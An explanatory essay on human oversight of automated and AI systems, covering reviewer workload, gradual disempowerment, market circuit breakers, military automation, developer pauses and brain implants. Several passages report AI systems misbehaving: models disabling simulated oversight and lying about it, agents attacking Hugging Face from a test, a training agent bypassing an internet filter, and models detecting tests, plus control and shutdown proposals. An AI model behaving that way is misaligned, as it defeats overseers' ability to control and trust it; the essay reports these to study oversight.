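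### Better displays and fewer approvals

Displays have a mixed record. A simpler display helped players steer a swarm. But in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined, telling people why the AI system reached its answer or how confident it was made no significant difference on average. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should.

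Bainbridge's advice about displays was more basic. Automatic systems should "fail obviously" and sound an alarm when they are making unusually large corrections to keep conditions normal. In the example of the leaking tank, the alarm would sound when the valve opened unusually far, long before the level fell. She also warned that too many flashing lights would confuse the operator.

Asking for fewer approvals would give reviewers more time for each. If only one in a thousand of the agents' actions needed a person's approval, people would review 360 actions an hour instead of 360,000. Four or five people could do this at 30 seconds per action, with some time to spare. Reid and colleagues recommend that automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects.

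Somebody then has to check this sorting, because if the rules class a dangerous action as routine, no person will see it. The direct evidence for dividing up the work in advance is also thin. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI systems separate parts of a task. The combinations scored 0.22 above the better of the two alone, but the uncertainty was so large that the true effect could be negative.

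Another AI system might do some of the checking. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine business, which lost money in the first month. Gardhouse and colleagues report that results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially in a second trial, which used better models and better oversight, including another AI agent as "CEO". But when the same system ran a machine at The Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because the models also changed between the two trials, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI overseer, and the overseer evidently failed to prevent the losses at the newspaper.

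### Testing the overseers and slowing the machines

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting mistakes for them to catch. Airport security already does this, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests for people who supervise agents, as do Mitchell and colleagues. If a reviewer misses the planted mistakes, the organisation can give them a break or more training.

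A test needs many planted mistakes to be informative. A reviewer who misses one mistake in seven still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all the mistakes in a test of twenty. The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones, which is difficult if nobody knows what the next real mistake will look like. Mitchell and colleagues add that measuring reviewers closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge the reviewers' performance.

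The simplest way to give people time is to make the machines wait. Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set a limit on how many requests each reviewer can handle in a given period. If the agents sent more than that, the organisation would have to slow them down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. No one has yet shown that companies under pressure to finish work quickly would keep to such a limit.

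An agent that edits documents can wait for a person to step in with little loss, but an aircraft in a stall cannot wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. If a process has to continue, people can handle a failure that leaves them several minutes to work out what is wrong. A shorter time may be enough if they have practised the first few actions until they can do them without thinking, which gives them time to work out the rest.

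A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, because no one could understand it quickly enough. Bainbridge thought that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide such a response and failure would be unacceptable.

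## Would people be forced to hand over control, and could they take it back?

Bainbridge advises against building a process that fails too fast for anyone to correct. That advice assumes the owner is free to refuse, but an owner whose rivals have already built one may see no choice.

People have a reason to hand control to a machine that does a job better, but three other things could keep them from taking it back. The first is competition, in which whoever keeps a person in the loop loses to someone who doesn't. The second is dependence, in which stopping the machine would be worse than putting up with what it does. The third is erosion, in which a company or government stops needing people to take part and so has less reason to do what they want.

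### The price of staying in charge

Suppose two firms run identical robot warehouses, and one pays people to approve every change of plan. If each firm would otherwise make a profit of 3 per cent and the approvals add 2 per cent to costs, the firm that uses them earns about a third of its rival's profit. If they add 4 per cent, it loses money and has to raise its prices, drop the approvals or close.

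The pressure disappears if the law makes both firms pay for approvals. Limits on lorry drivers' hours cost every haulage firm money, but as long as inspectors enforce them, no firm gains by working its drivers to exhaustion. Competition therefore forces firms to hand over control only where oversight is expensive and nobody can impose it on all of them.

People may also begin to hand over control before machines replace them at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but the people in them mostly pass on the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values.

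Dependence can make control too expensive to take back. Suppose a warehouse's software has a fault that wastes $1 million a year, and replacing it would mean closing for 60 days at a cost of $200,000 a day. The owner would have to spend $12 million to save $1 million a year, and will probably live with the fault. If people could handle half the orders by hand during the replacement, the cost would fall to $6 million. If a second supplier's software were ready to run, the cost might fall to almost nothing.

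Warwick and Kaczynski both described machines that people would depend on too much to switch off. Both treated the harm from a shutdown as fixed, but preparation can reduce that harm if somebody funds it in advance.

### Gradual disempowerment

The gradual erosion of human control is harder to notice because every machine may be working properly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this erosion could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

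Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also depend on people, which the researchers think matters more. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour. An economy like that needs healthy workers and customers with money.

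If AI did most of the work, the economy could do without people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI could eventually do those too. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for people that mostly don't apply to software. Once students and firms expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn or teach it, so the machines become necessary sooner.

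Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A state that taxed AI companies and kept order with machines would need people much less. In culture, a belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

Trying to fix one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money to spend, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies made rich by AI can also lobby against the rules meant to restrain them.

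Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between a relative and an absolute loss of power. In a relative loss, people grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Their proposals include measuring it, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

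A fleet of warehouse robots could contribute to this erosion even if the owner sets the goals, the robots keep to their limits, and the stop button works. The robots replace workers who were able to go on strike, which robots can't do. Good supervisory control of each machine therefore doesn't protect people from the erosion.

The nearest existing comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for citizens' schools and healthcare while allowing them little say in politics, which looks more like a relative loss of power than an absolute one. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process), wrongly says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty.

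Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This supports the paper's advice to act early, while governments still have a reason to act. But a token tax would make a government's income depend on AI, so the tax wouldn't make the government need its citizens again.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises the objection that people would still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to whoever owns the companies and computers. Most people might lose their economic power, but a few would gain a great deal. The notes also give reasons to doubt that the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would let themselves lose control. They are few enough to negotiate with one another, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger.

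The writer guesses that if AI systems do what people intend, all human beings losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI whose goals conflict with people's intentions. This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but people who own no shares could still lose power.

The notes add that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to a well-designed AI could increase their control over the results. How useful that time is depends on how much power people still have when they notice the problem. The writer also sketches a future in which even the owners lose out. In it, about twenty AI companies compete, customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and people who insist on truthful systems fall behind. The writer found this scenario more convincing than expected.

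In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that in such scenarios each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster with almost no opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it, as they have with earlier technologies. He borrows an image from the historian Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

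History supports Jedlička's expectation of conflict, but the opponents wouldn't necessarily win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and states that resist will lose ground to those that don't, and that protest weakens as governments rely less on human cooperation. If both accounts are right, strikes and protests would be more effective early, while employers and governments still need the people taking part.

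### What experts count as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control strictly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The review found that current systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

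For people to lose control in this way, a system would need the ability to undermine it, a tendency to use that ability, and access to something important. In laboratory tests, models have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so, but they have usually failed in basic ways or been caught.

Some of this evidence goes out of date quickly. According to the review, published in February, agents reliably failed at longer tasks. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. They were evidently more capable than the review had described, although nothing suggests that OpenAI would have found it extremely difficult to stop them once it knew what they were doing.

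The finding also has little bearing on gradual disempowerment, because that part of the review covers only systems that actively undermine control, not the passive loss of control that comes from relying too much on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds and adds that people might lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

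### Five seconds in Chicago, 45 minutes at Knight

Financial traders handed fast trading to machines years ago, because a trader who waits for a person to react loses to faster rivals. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the share prices of large American companies. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

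Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers in Chicago stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares went on falling for a few minutes, some to a cent, while a few jumped to $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 per cent. Most prices had recovered by three o'clock, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

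The five-second pause gave people little time to think, but it helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. People had more to do at the firms whose systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, because someone there had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading.

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had the authority to stop its trading system but didn't know what was wrong with it. Engineers had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one, where an old program started running again when the market opened at 9:30. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

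The system had sent automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers began to produce the same error, and the losses grew.

After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced longer pauses. If a share's price stays at the limit of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Regulators also changed an older rule so that a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes, as it did on four days in March 2020. Fifteen minutes gives people time to find out what has happened and change their orders.

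These halts stop everyone at once, so no firm loses out to competitors by waiting. Another 15-minute pause is also manageable for a market that already closes every night. But price changes trigger the halts, so they gave little protection to Knight, whose losses were spread across 154 stocks. A badly designed halt can even add to a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, apparently because traders rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the rule.

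Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes similar circuit breakers for AI systems that interact too fast for people to oversee. They should work where disconnecting the systems is enough to stop the trouble. An AI trying to escape control would adapt to them, so for that case Gruetzemacher wants a planned series of stronger measures, up to shutting down power supplies. The comparison with markets is limited even for accidents, because share trades pass through a small number of exchanges and dealers that regulators can order to stop, while AI agents belonging to many companies have no such common point.

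### Nobody can halt both armies

No authority can stop both sides in a war at once, as an exchange can halt trading, and an army that slows its machines when its enemy does not gives the enemy time. Jamming in Ukraine adds to the pressure to automate, because a drone that needs its operator's radio signal may lose it just before reaching the target. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that finishes the attack. Ukrainian units have also used small swarms in which people choose the target and the drones coordinate the timing of their strikes.

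Yet both sides also fly drones that trail kilometres of optical fibre, which jammers can't block, so the operator can steer all the way to the target. Jamming is a reason to automate, but here engineers found a way to keep the person in control.

The pressure for speed also depends on the task. If a hundred drones approach a base at 40 metres a second and radar detects them four kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds, or one second per drone, which is too little to approve each shot. An officer could still authorise the guns to fire at any drone in that airspace for the next ten minutes. Choosing which building to attack tomorrow has no such deadline. Speed is therefore a much better reason to automate defence against incoming weapons than to automate attacks on people, though an army that has automated its defences may be tempted to automate its attacks too.

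Rivals can sometimes agree not to hand over control to machines. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other complies, but both have reason to fear a nuclear war that a machine starts by mistake. A similar agreement would be harder to reach for small drones, which are already useful in battle.

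Companies that supply AI also face military pressure. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. The contract that collapsed was worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

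In August a California judge struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the upheld designation covers risks from "any person", whereas the law behind the other concerns adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by November.

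The Pentagon feared that people could die if Anthropic's model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Both sides could claim to be defending human control, because Anthropic wanted to keep its model out of weapons that act without a person and the Pentagon didn't want a supplier's model to override its commanders.

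The dispute is a clear example of competition, because a supplier that refuses a condition can lose the work to one that accepts it. It is also modest evidence against dependence, since the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products about eight months after the designation. But replacing one company's model is much easier than doing without AI. The dispute doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon.

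### A developer can stop

OpenAI halted some of its work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reports in *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which they used tools. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved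 the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

A leading developer can therefore stop, even with a lot of money at stake. But OpenAI stopped voluntarily and could choose when to resume, and its rivals didn't wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the following week.

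Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer, but in February it had dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A trading halt binds every firm, so no firm falls behind the others by stopping. No one yet has the power to halt all AI developers in the same way.

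Holding back a new model is also easier than withdrawing an old one. No hospital or warehouse had come to rely on GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it disrupted nobody's work. The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a company from stopping, but they aren't much evidence of how hard it is to withdraw a system people rely on.

### When there is no way back

Sienicki and Sienicki consider a gradual loss of human power permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. People might have no fallback, no remaining skill or no one with authority, or the system might resist correction.

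A fallback is another way to do the work. If a new warehouse has no lighting and its aisles are too narrow for people, nobody can carry the shelves by hand, even if the owner wants to switch off the robots. The owner could rebuild the warehouse, but customers may leave before it is finished.

People can recover a lost skill if somebody remains to teach it. In the 2000s the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the course back in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. It still had books and experienced navigators. A skill that nobody has practised for two generations would take much longer to recover, and people might need it before they had relearned it.

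People can lose the authority to stop a fleet even while the stop button works. If a delivery fleet uses one company's robots, another's software and a third's network, each company's contract may forbid it to stop the service alone. A court or government could settle the matter if it is still willing to act for the people affected. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would be willing to do so if it no longer needed its citizens.

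Resistance is the most serious of these conditions. Given enough time, people can rebuild a warehouse, retrain staff or change a contract, but a system that resists might undo their work. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, or persuade people to release it. He therefore recommends physical shutdown controls, such as a power station switch that only a person can operate, and protected supplies of food and medicine, so that a government could use those controls without causing shortages.

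A warehouse owner can test for the first three problems by switching the software off for a day and seeing whether the staff can cope. This is a poor test for resistance, because a system might behave differently when nobody is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly detect when they are being tested.

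## Who adapts to whom, and could people be upgraded to keep up?

The five-step argument concludes that people without control must adapt to the machines that have it. People who work in a warehouse that cannot run without its software have probably adapted already, but "adapt" can mean at least four things: people can change how they work, their surroundings, what they want, or their own bodies. One change doesn't always bring another. For example, a packer may work faster all day because robots set the pace but still want a slower life.

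### Keeping up with the shelves

In older warehouses, workers walk the aisles to collect the items in an order. In many newer ones, robots bring the shelves to a worker who stands in one place. If each item takes 27 seconds of walking and 9 seconds of picking and scanning, a worker on foot handles 100 items an hour. With the next shelf always waiting, the same worker can handle 400, but then reaches and bends four times as often, without the rest that walking gave their arms.

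Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had fewer severe injuries but more minor ones, which is consistent with robots sparing people some dangerous work and leaving them with more repetitive work.

The pace depends on the owner as well as the robots. If the owner set each shelf to arrive three seconds later, the worker in the example would handle 300 items an hour, still three times the old rate. Governments can also intervene. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that stop them from taking breaks or using the toilet.

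People had to hurry to keep up with machines long before there were warehouse robots. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described clerks who booked hotel rooms by telephone with a computer's help. He explained that a clerk who completes dozens of bookings an hour can give each caller only a few moments. He saw a wider pattern in which fast systems need fast people, but he gave no measurements of how common it was.

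### Taking orders from software

AI may soon tell many more people what to do with their hands. In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) argues that computers will direct people's physical work before robots can do it, much as navigation software directs drivers. He calls this "teleoperating" people, reversing the word's usual meaning, in which a person steers a distant machine.

Navigation software also reverses the arrangement in the F-16, where computers make the fastest corrections and the pilot decides where to go. The driver steers and brakes, while the software picks the route. Drivers have plenty of time to choose a route from a map, but they leave the choice to the software because it has more information about the traffic. People can therefore lose slower decisions to machines as well as fast ones, although the driver still picks the destination and can ignore the directions.

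Kaufman tried something similar when he put a music app into Apple's Mac App Store. He set the goal, and an AI system worked out the steps, changed the app to fit Apple's rules and told him which buttons to click. He registered as a developer, tidied up the description and recorded a demonstration that involved whistling. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt. Kaufman found the work fairly mindless and checked only loosely for mistakes. He expects people to stop checking at all as the systems improve.

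He thinks the most likely jobs are those where the movements are simple, timing isn't critical and employers pay well for knowledge. Air-conditioning technicians, who typically need no licence, might come before electricians, and surgeons might come much later. Beginners wearing glasses with cameras could do perhaps 90 per cent of a job and leave the rest to experts.

There is little evidence for this. Kaufman's example took place almost entirely on a computer, and he knew enough to notice a foolish instruction, but a beginner working on a fuse box may not. He points out that apprentice electricians also learn by following instructions, but their teacher is in the room and can notice if something starts to burn.

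If he is right, it matters who sets the goals. Kaufman chose to publish his app, but he also imagines a company founder directing AI systems that direct the employees. The employees would obey software all day, but the founder would still be in charge. He expects the practice to be productive but mostly bad, mainly because it would speed up AI progress and leave society less time to prepare.

### Taking the blame

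Some jobs also change in who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes systems in which the nearest operator is blamed for a failure he or she could barely control. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and their other readings suggested there was too much water, so they turned off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

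Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems in how the plant worked, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. But people had also designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Uber shared the blame because it relied on a person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

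Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes too, but she argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. A rule that merely requires a human overseer can make this imbalance worse. If a company assigns one reviewer to a thousand software agents, the reviewer can be blamed for the agents' errors but can't catch many of them.

### Rebuilding the surroundings

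People also change places to suit machines, by levelling floors for robots or building dark aisles too narrow for people. Such changes sometimes save people from adapting. For example, a fence around the robots means packers don't have to learn how the robots move.

Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist whom Winner discusses at length, thought that this had been happening to the whole world for two centuries. He argued that traditional societies had the wrong tools, institutions and habits for modern technology, so people gradually replaced them. Even bread changed to suit the factories that made it. Winner admits that Ellul's case rests on piling up examples. The examples show that such changes are common, but not that people could never refuse or reverse one.

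Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, applies a similar idea to AI. He imagines an AI system that secretly wants people to build power stations, make chips and mine rare earths for it, then points out that people already do all this without being forced. The comparison proves little. A city that deepens its harbour for larger ships isn't controlled by them. Companies build data centres because they expect to make money, and they can stop if they don't.

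### Wanting what the machine provides

A person might keep the power to set a machine's goals and still lose something if the machine had shaped those goals. Winner called this "reverse adaptation" and defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

In reverse adaptation, a tool comes to define the aim it was meant to serve. Winner's examples include the desire to get about, which becomes the desire to own a car, and the need to communicate, which becomes the need for a telephone. People then also want the roads and telephone network that these require. He also made fun of speed-reading courses, which treat reading as taking in as many words a minute as possible and leave no time to think about them.

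Winner described two ways this happens. People who have to be fast and efficient at work may start to value speed and efficiency everywhere, and organisations may arrange their decisions so that only those qualities count. He recalled a researcher who came to ask about his attitude to the gas company. The form let him agree or disagree that the company's employees were prompt and courteous, but it had no space for his opinion that such companies should not be privately owned, so the company never learned of it.

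The same could happen in the warehouse with a thousand robots. If the manager's screen shows shelves per hour but not how tired the packers are, she may come to judge a day by the number of shelves. She still sets every goal, and the robots obey her. Supervisory control leaves the top layer of decisions to people, but reverse adaptation would weaken that control by changing the goals they choose.

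But it is hard to tell reverse adaptation from ordinary learning. People often find out what they want by discovering what is possible, as when someone buys a telescope and becomes interested in Saturn. Winner would need a test to separate the two, perhaps whether people would still endorse the new aim after thinking about what they gave up for it. He also chose his examples to fit the idea. He did not claim that the change was inevitable, but he found it hard to see how it could be avoided in the long run.

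### Altering the astronaut

The most literal way to adapt is to change the body. Before anyone had been to space, the scientist Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline proposed altering astronauts to live there. Their paper *Cyborgs and Space* (1960) compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes some water along to live on land. It suggested lowering the body's temperature on long flights and replacing the lungs with a fuel cell that would turn carbon dioxide back into oxygen. A capsule under the skin, of a kind researchers had already tested in rats, would release drugs automatically. Clynes and Kline called a person extended in this way a "cyborg".

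Their purpose was almost the opposite of the fifth step. They wanted people to adapt to space so that astronauts would not have to tend machines. An astronaut who constantly had to adjust equipment to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine", they wrote. If devices in the body did this automatically, the astronaut would be free to explore and think.

However, one of their proposals gave control to somebody else. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medicine, so they wanted a companion or someone on Earth to be able to trigger the dose. This might save a crew, but it also shows that a device inside the body can give power to whoever operates it.

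Space agencies have mostly adapted the surroundings rather than people. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, breathing air much like Earth's. Automatic equipment keeps that air breathable, so people can live near Earth without giving up their lungs. Clynes and Kline also considered voyages lasting thousands of years, but nobody has tested either approach for voyages that long.

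Kevin Warwick, who had predicted that people would lose control to machines, experimented on himself. In 1998 a surgeon put a chip in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights in his building. Four years later, electrodes in a nerve in his arm let him control a robot hand across the Atlantic. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a brain implant linked to a robot could not greatly shorten communication with distant planets, although Mullen suggests in *Future Space Explorers Could Be Humans 2.0* that it could.

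An implant might slightly shorten an operator's reaction delay. Under the earlier rule for proportional feedback, cutting that delay from 0.2 seconds to 0.15 would let the operator balance a robot whose lean doubled every 0.10 seconds instead of every 0.14. That would help with a few nearby machines but make no practical difference for controlling robots on Mars.

### How fast is a brain implant?

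Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, argues that people need a faster connection to computers to keep pace with AI. In 2024 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that he expected implants to reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years.

Measured rates are far lower. In one common test, people use a cursor to pick squares in a grid. Someone who picks one correct square a second from about a thousand sends roughly 10 bits per second. In a 2017 Stanford University study, three people with implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, according to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026).

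If the two tests are comparable, the best rate roughly tripled in nine years, doubling about every five and a half. At that pace, it would take about 90 more years to reach a million bits per second. Progress could speed up, but it would have to speed up enormously to meet Musk's date.

Neuralink reports that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). So its best result with an implant is only a little faster.

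Speech implants have improved too. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whom a nerve disease had left paralysed, with speech that was hard to understand. When he tried to speak, a computer turned his brain signals into text. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job, and averaged 56 words a minute. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. Neuralink reports 75 words a minute for a prototype, but El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that this result has not been scientifically certified.

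The table converts these speeds to bits at about one bit per letter, as in Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typist. It includes two typing systems in which people imagine moving their fingers.

| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled typist copying a manuscript | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink speech prototype | 75 | 6 |
| Speech implant used at home | 56 | 5 |
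| Neuralink imagined typing, best speed | 40 | 3 |
| Imagined typing by a patient in the BrainGate trial | 22 | 2 |

Paradromics reports a higher figure, more than 200 bits per second, in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026). The result comes from a preclinical benchmark, used before trials in people. It shows how much information the device can carry, but not how quickly a person can decide what to send.

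### A faster way out

A faster output channel helps only if output is what slows a person down. Suppose someone takes a minute to decide what to ask for and ten seconds to say it. An infinitely fast implant would cut the total from 70 seconds to 60. A paralysed person who needs ten minutes to spell out the same request would finish in one minute instead of eleven. This is why the implants are already valuable to patients but might do little for Musk's healthy customers.

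If people make deliberate choices at about 10 bits per second, a connection that carries a million bits per second would be 99.999 per cent unused. The implants don't prove that thought is the limit, since a poor electrode could also keep the rate down. But one result suggests that the person matters as well as the device. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the BrainGate patient learned to type faster, reaching 110 characters a minute after starting at 30 to 40, while the decoding software's design stayed the same and its accuracy remained stable.

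An implant might be able to send more than deliberate choices, such as a mental picture that would take minutes to describe, but sending a picture quickly is different from judging a thousand proposals quickly. A person would have to understand more each second to keep pace with AI as an overseer, and none of these measurements tests that.

A person can also delegate the thinking to a computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes a feature Neuralink has tested that lets a patient think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an AI agent then carries out alone. This is a great help to someone who cannot speak or type, but it works because the order is short, and most people can already type a short order. It is supervisory control, with the usual problem of checking what the agent did.

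### Useless or overruled?

Some writers think that people will become obsolete. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would outdo people and succeed them as their descendants, and he welcomed this. The philosopher Günther Anders argued instead, in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), that people felt ashamed beside the perfection of their own products and could no longer imagine what those products, above all the atomic bomb, might do.

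The claim is easier to defend for spacecraft. James Hughes, a medical ethicist, told Mullen that in 200 years human beings are probably "not going to be a factor" in colonising space. Machines don't need food or air, and they tolerate radiation better. Even if no human ever leaves the solar system, though, people on Earth could still decide which probes to launch and what they should look for.

Proof that machines can do every job better than people would not show that they had authority over people, because usefulness and power are different things. A retired shareholder may do no work and still vote to replace a company's directors. An enslaved person may do valuable work and have no say, and the people in Stock's story are extremely useful to the AI, which has all the power.

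If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, however, people who are no longer useful could lose power over time, unless they have rights that don't depend on being useful and institutions strong enough to enforce them.

### Machines that fit people

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave a more hopeful answer in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He tracked his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and drawing graphs. A computer that did this work would free much more of his time than a faster way to give the computer orders. But Licklider also thought that machines might eventually think better without people, so he didn't promise the partnership would last.

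The motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago was that science finds, industry applies and man conforms. In *Things That Make Us Smart* (1993), the cognitive scientist and designer Donald Norman objected to this idea and proposed that technology should conform to people instead.

Engineers working on Neuralink's speech implant spent 72 hours at a patient's home because, without implants of their own, they cannot feel whether a design is good. According to Tesla Mag, they built a feature that detects when the patient is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button, and another that lets him call his wife in a generated voice. The account comes from the company, so it probably leaves out the failures, though that doesn't make it implausible.

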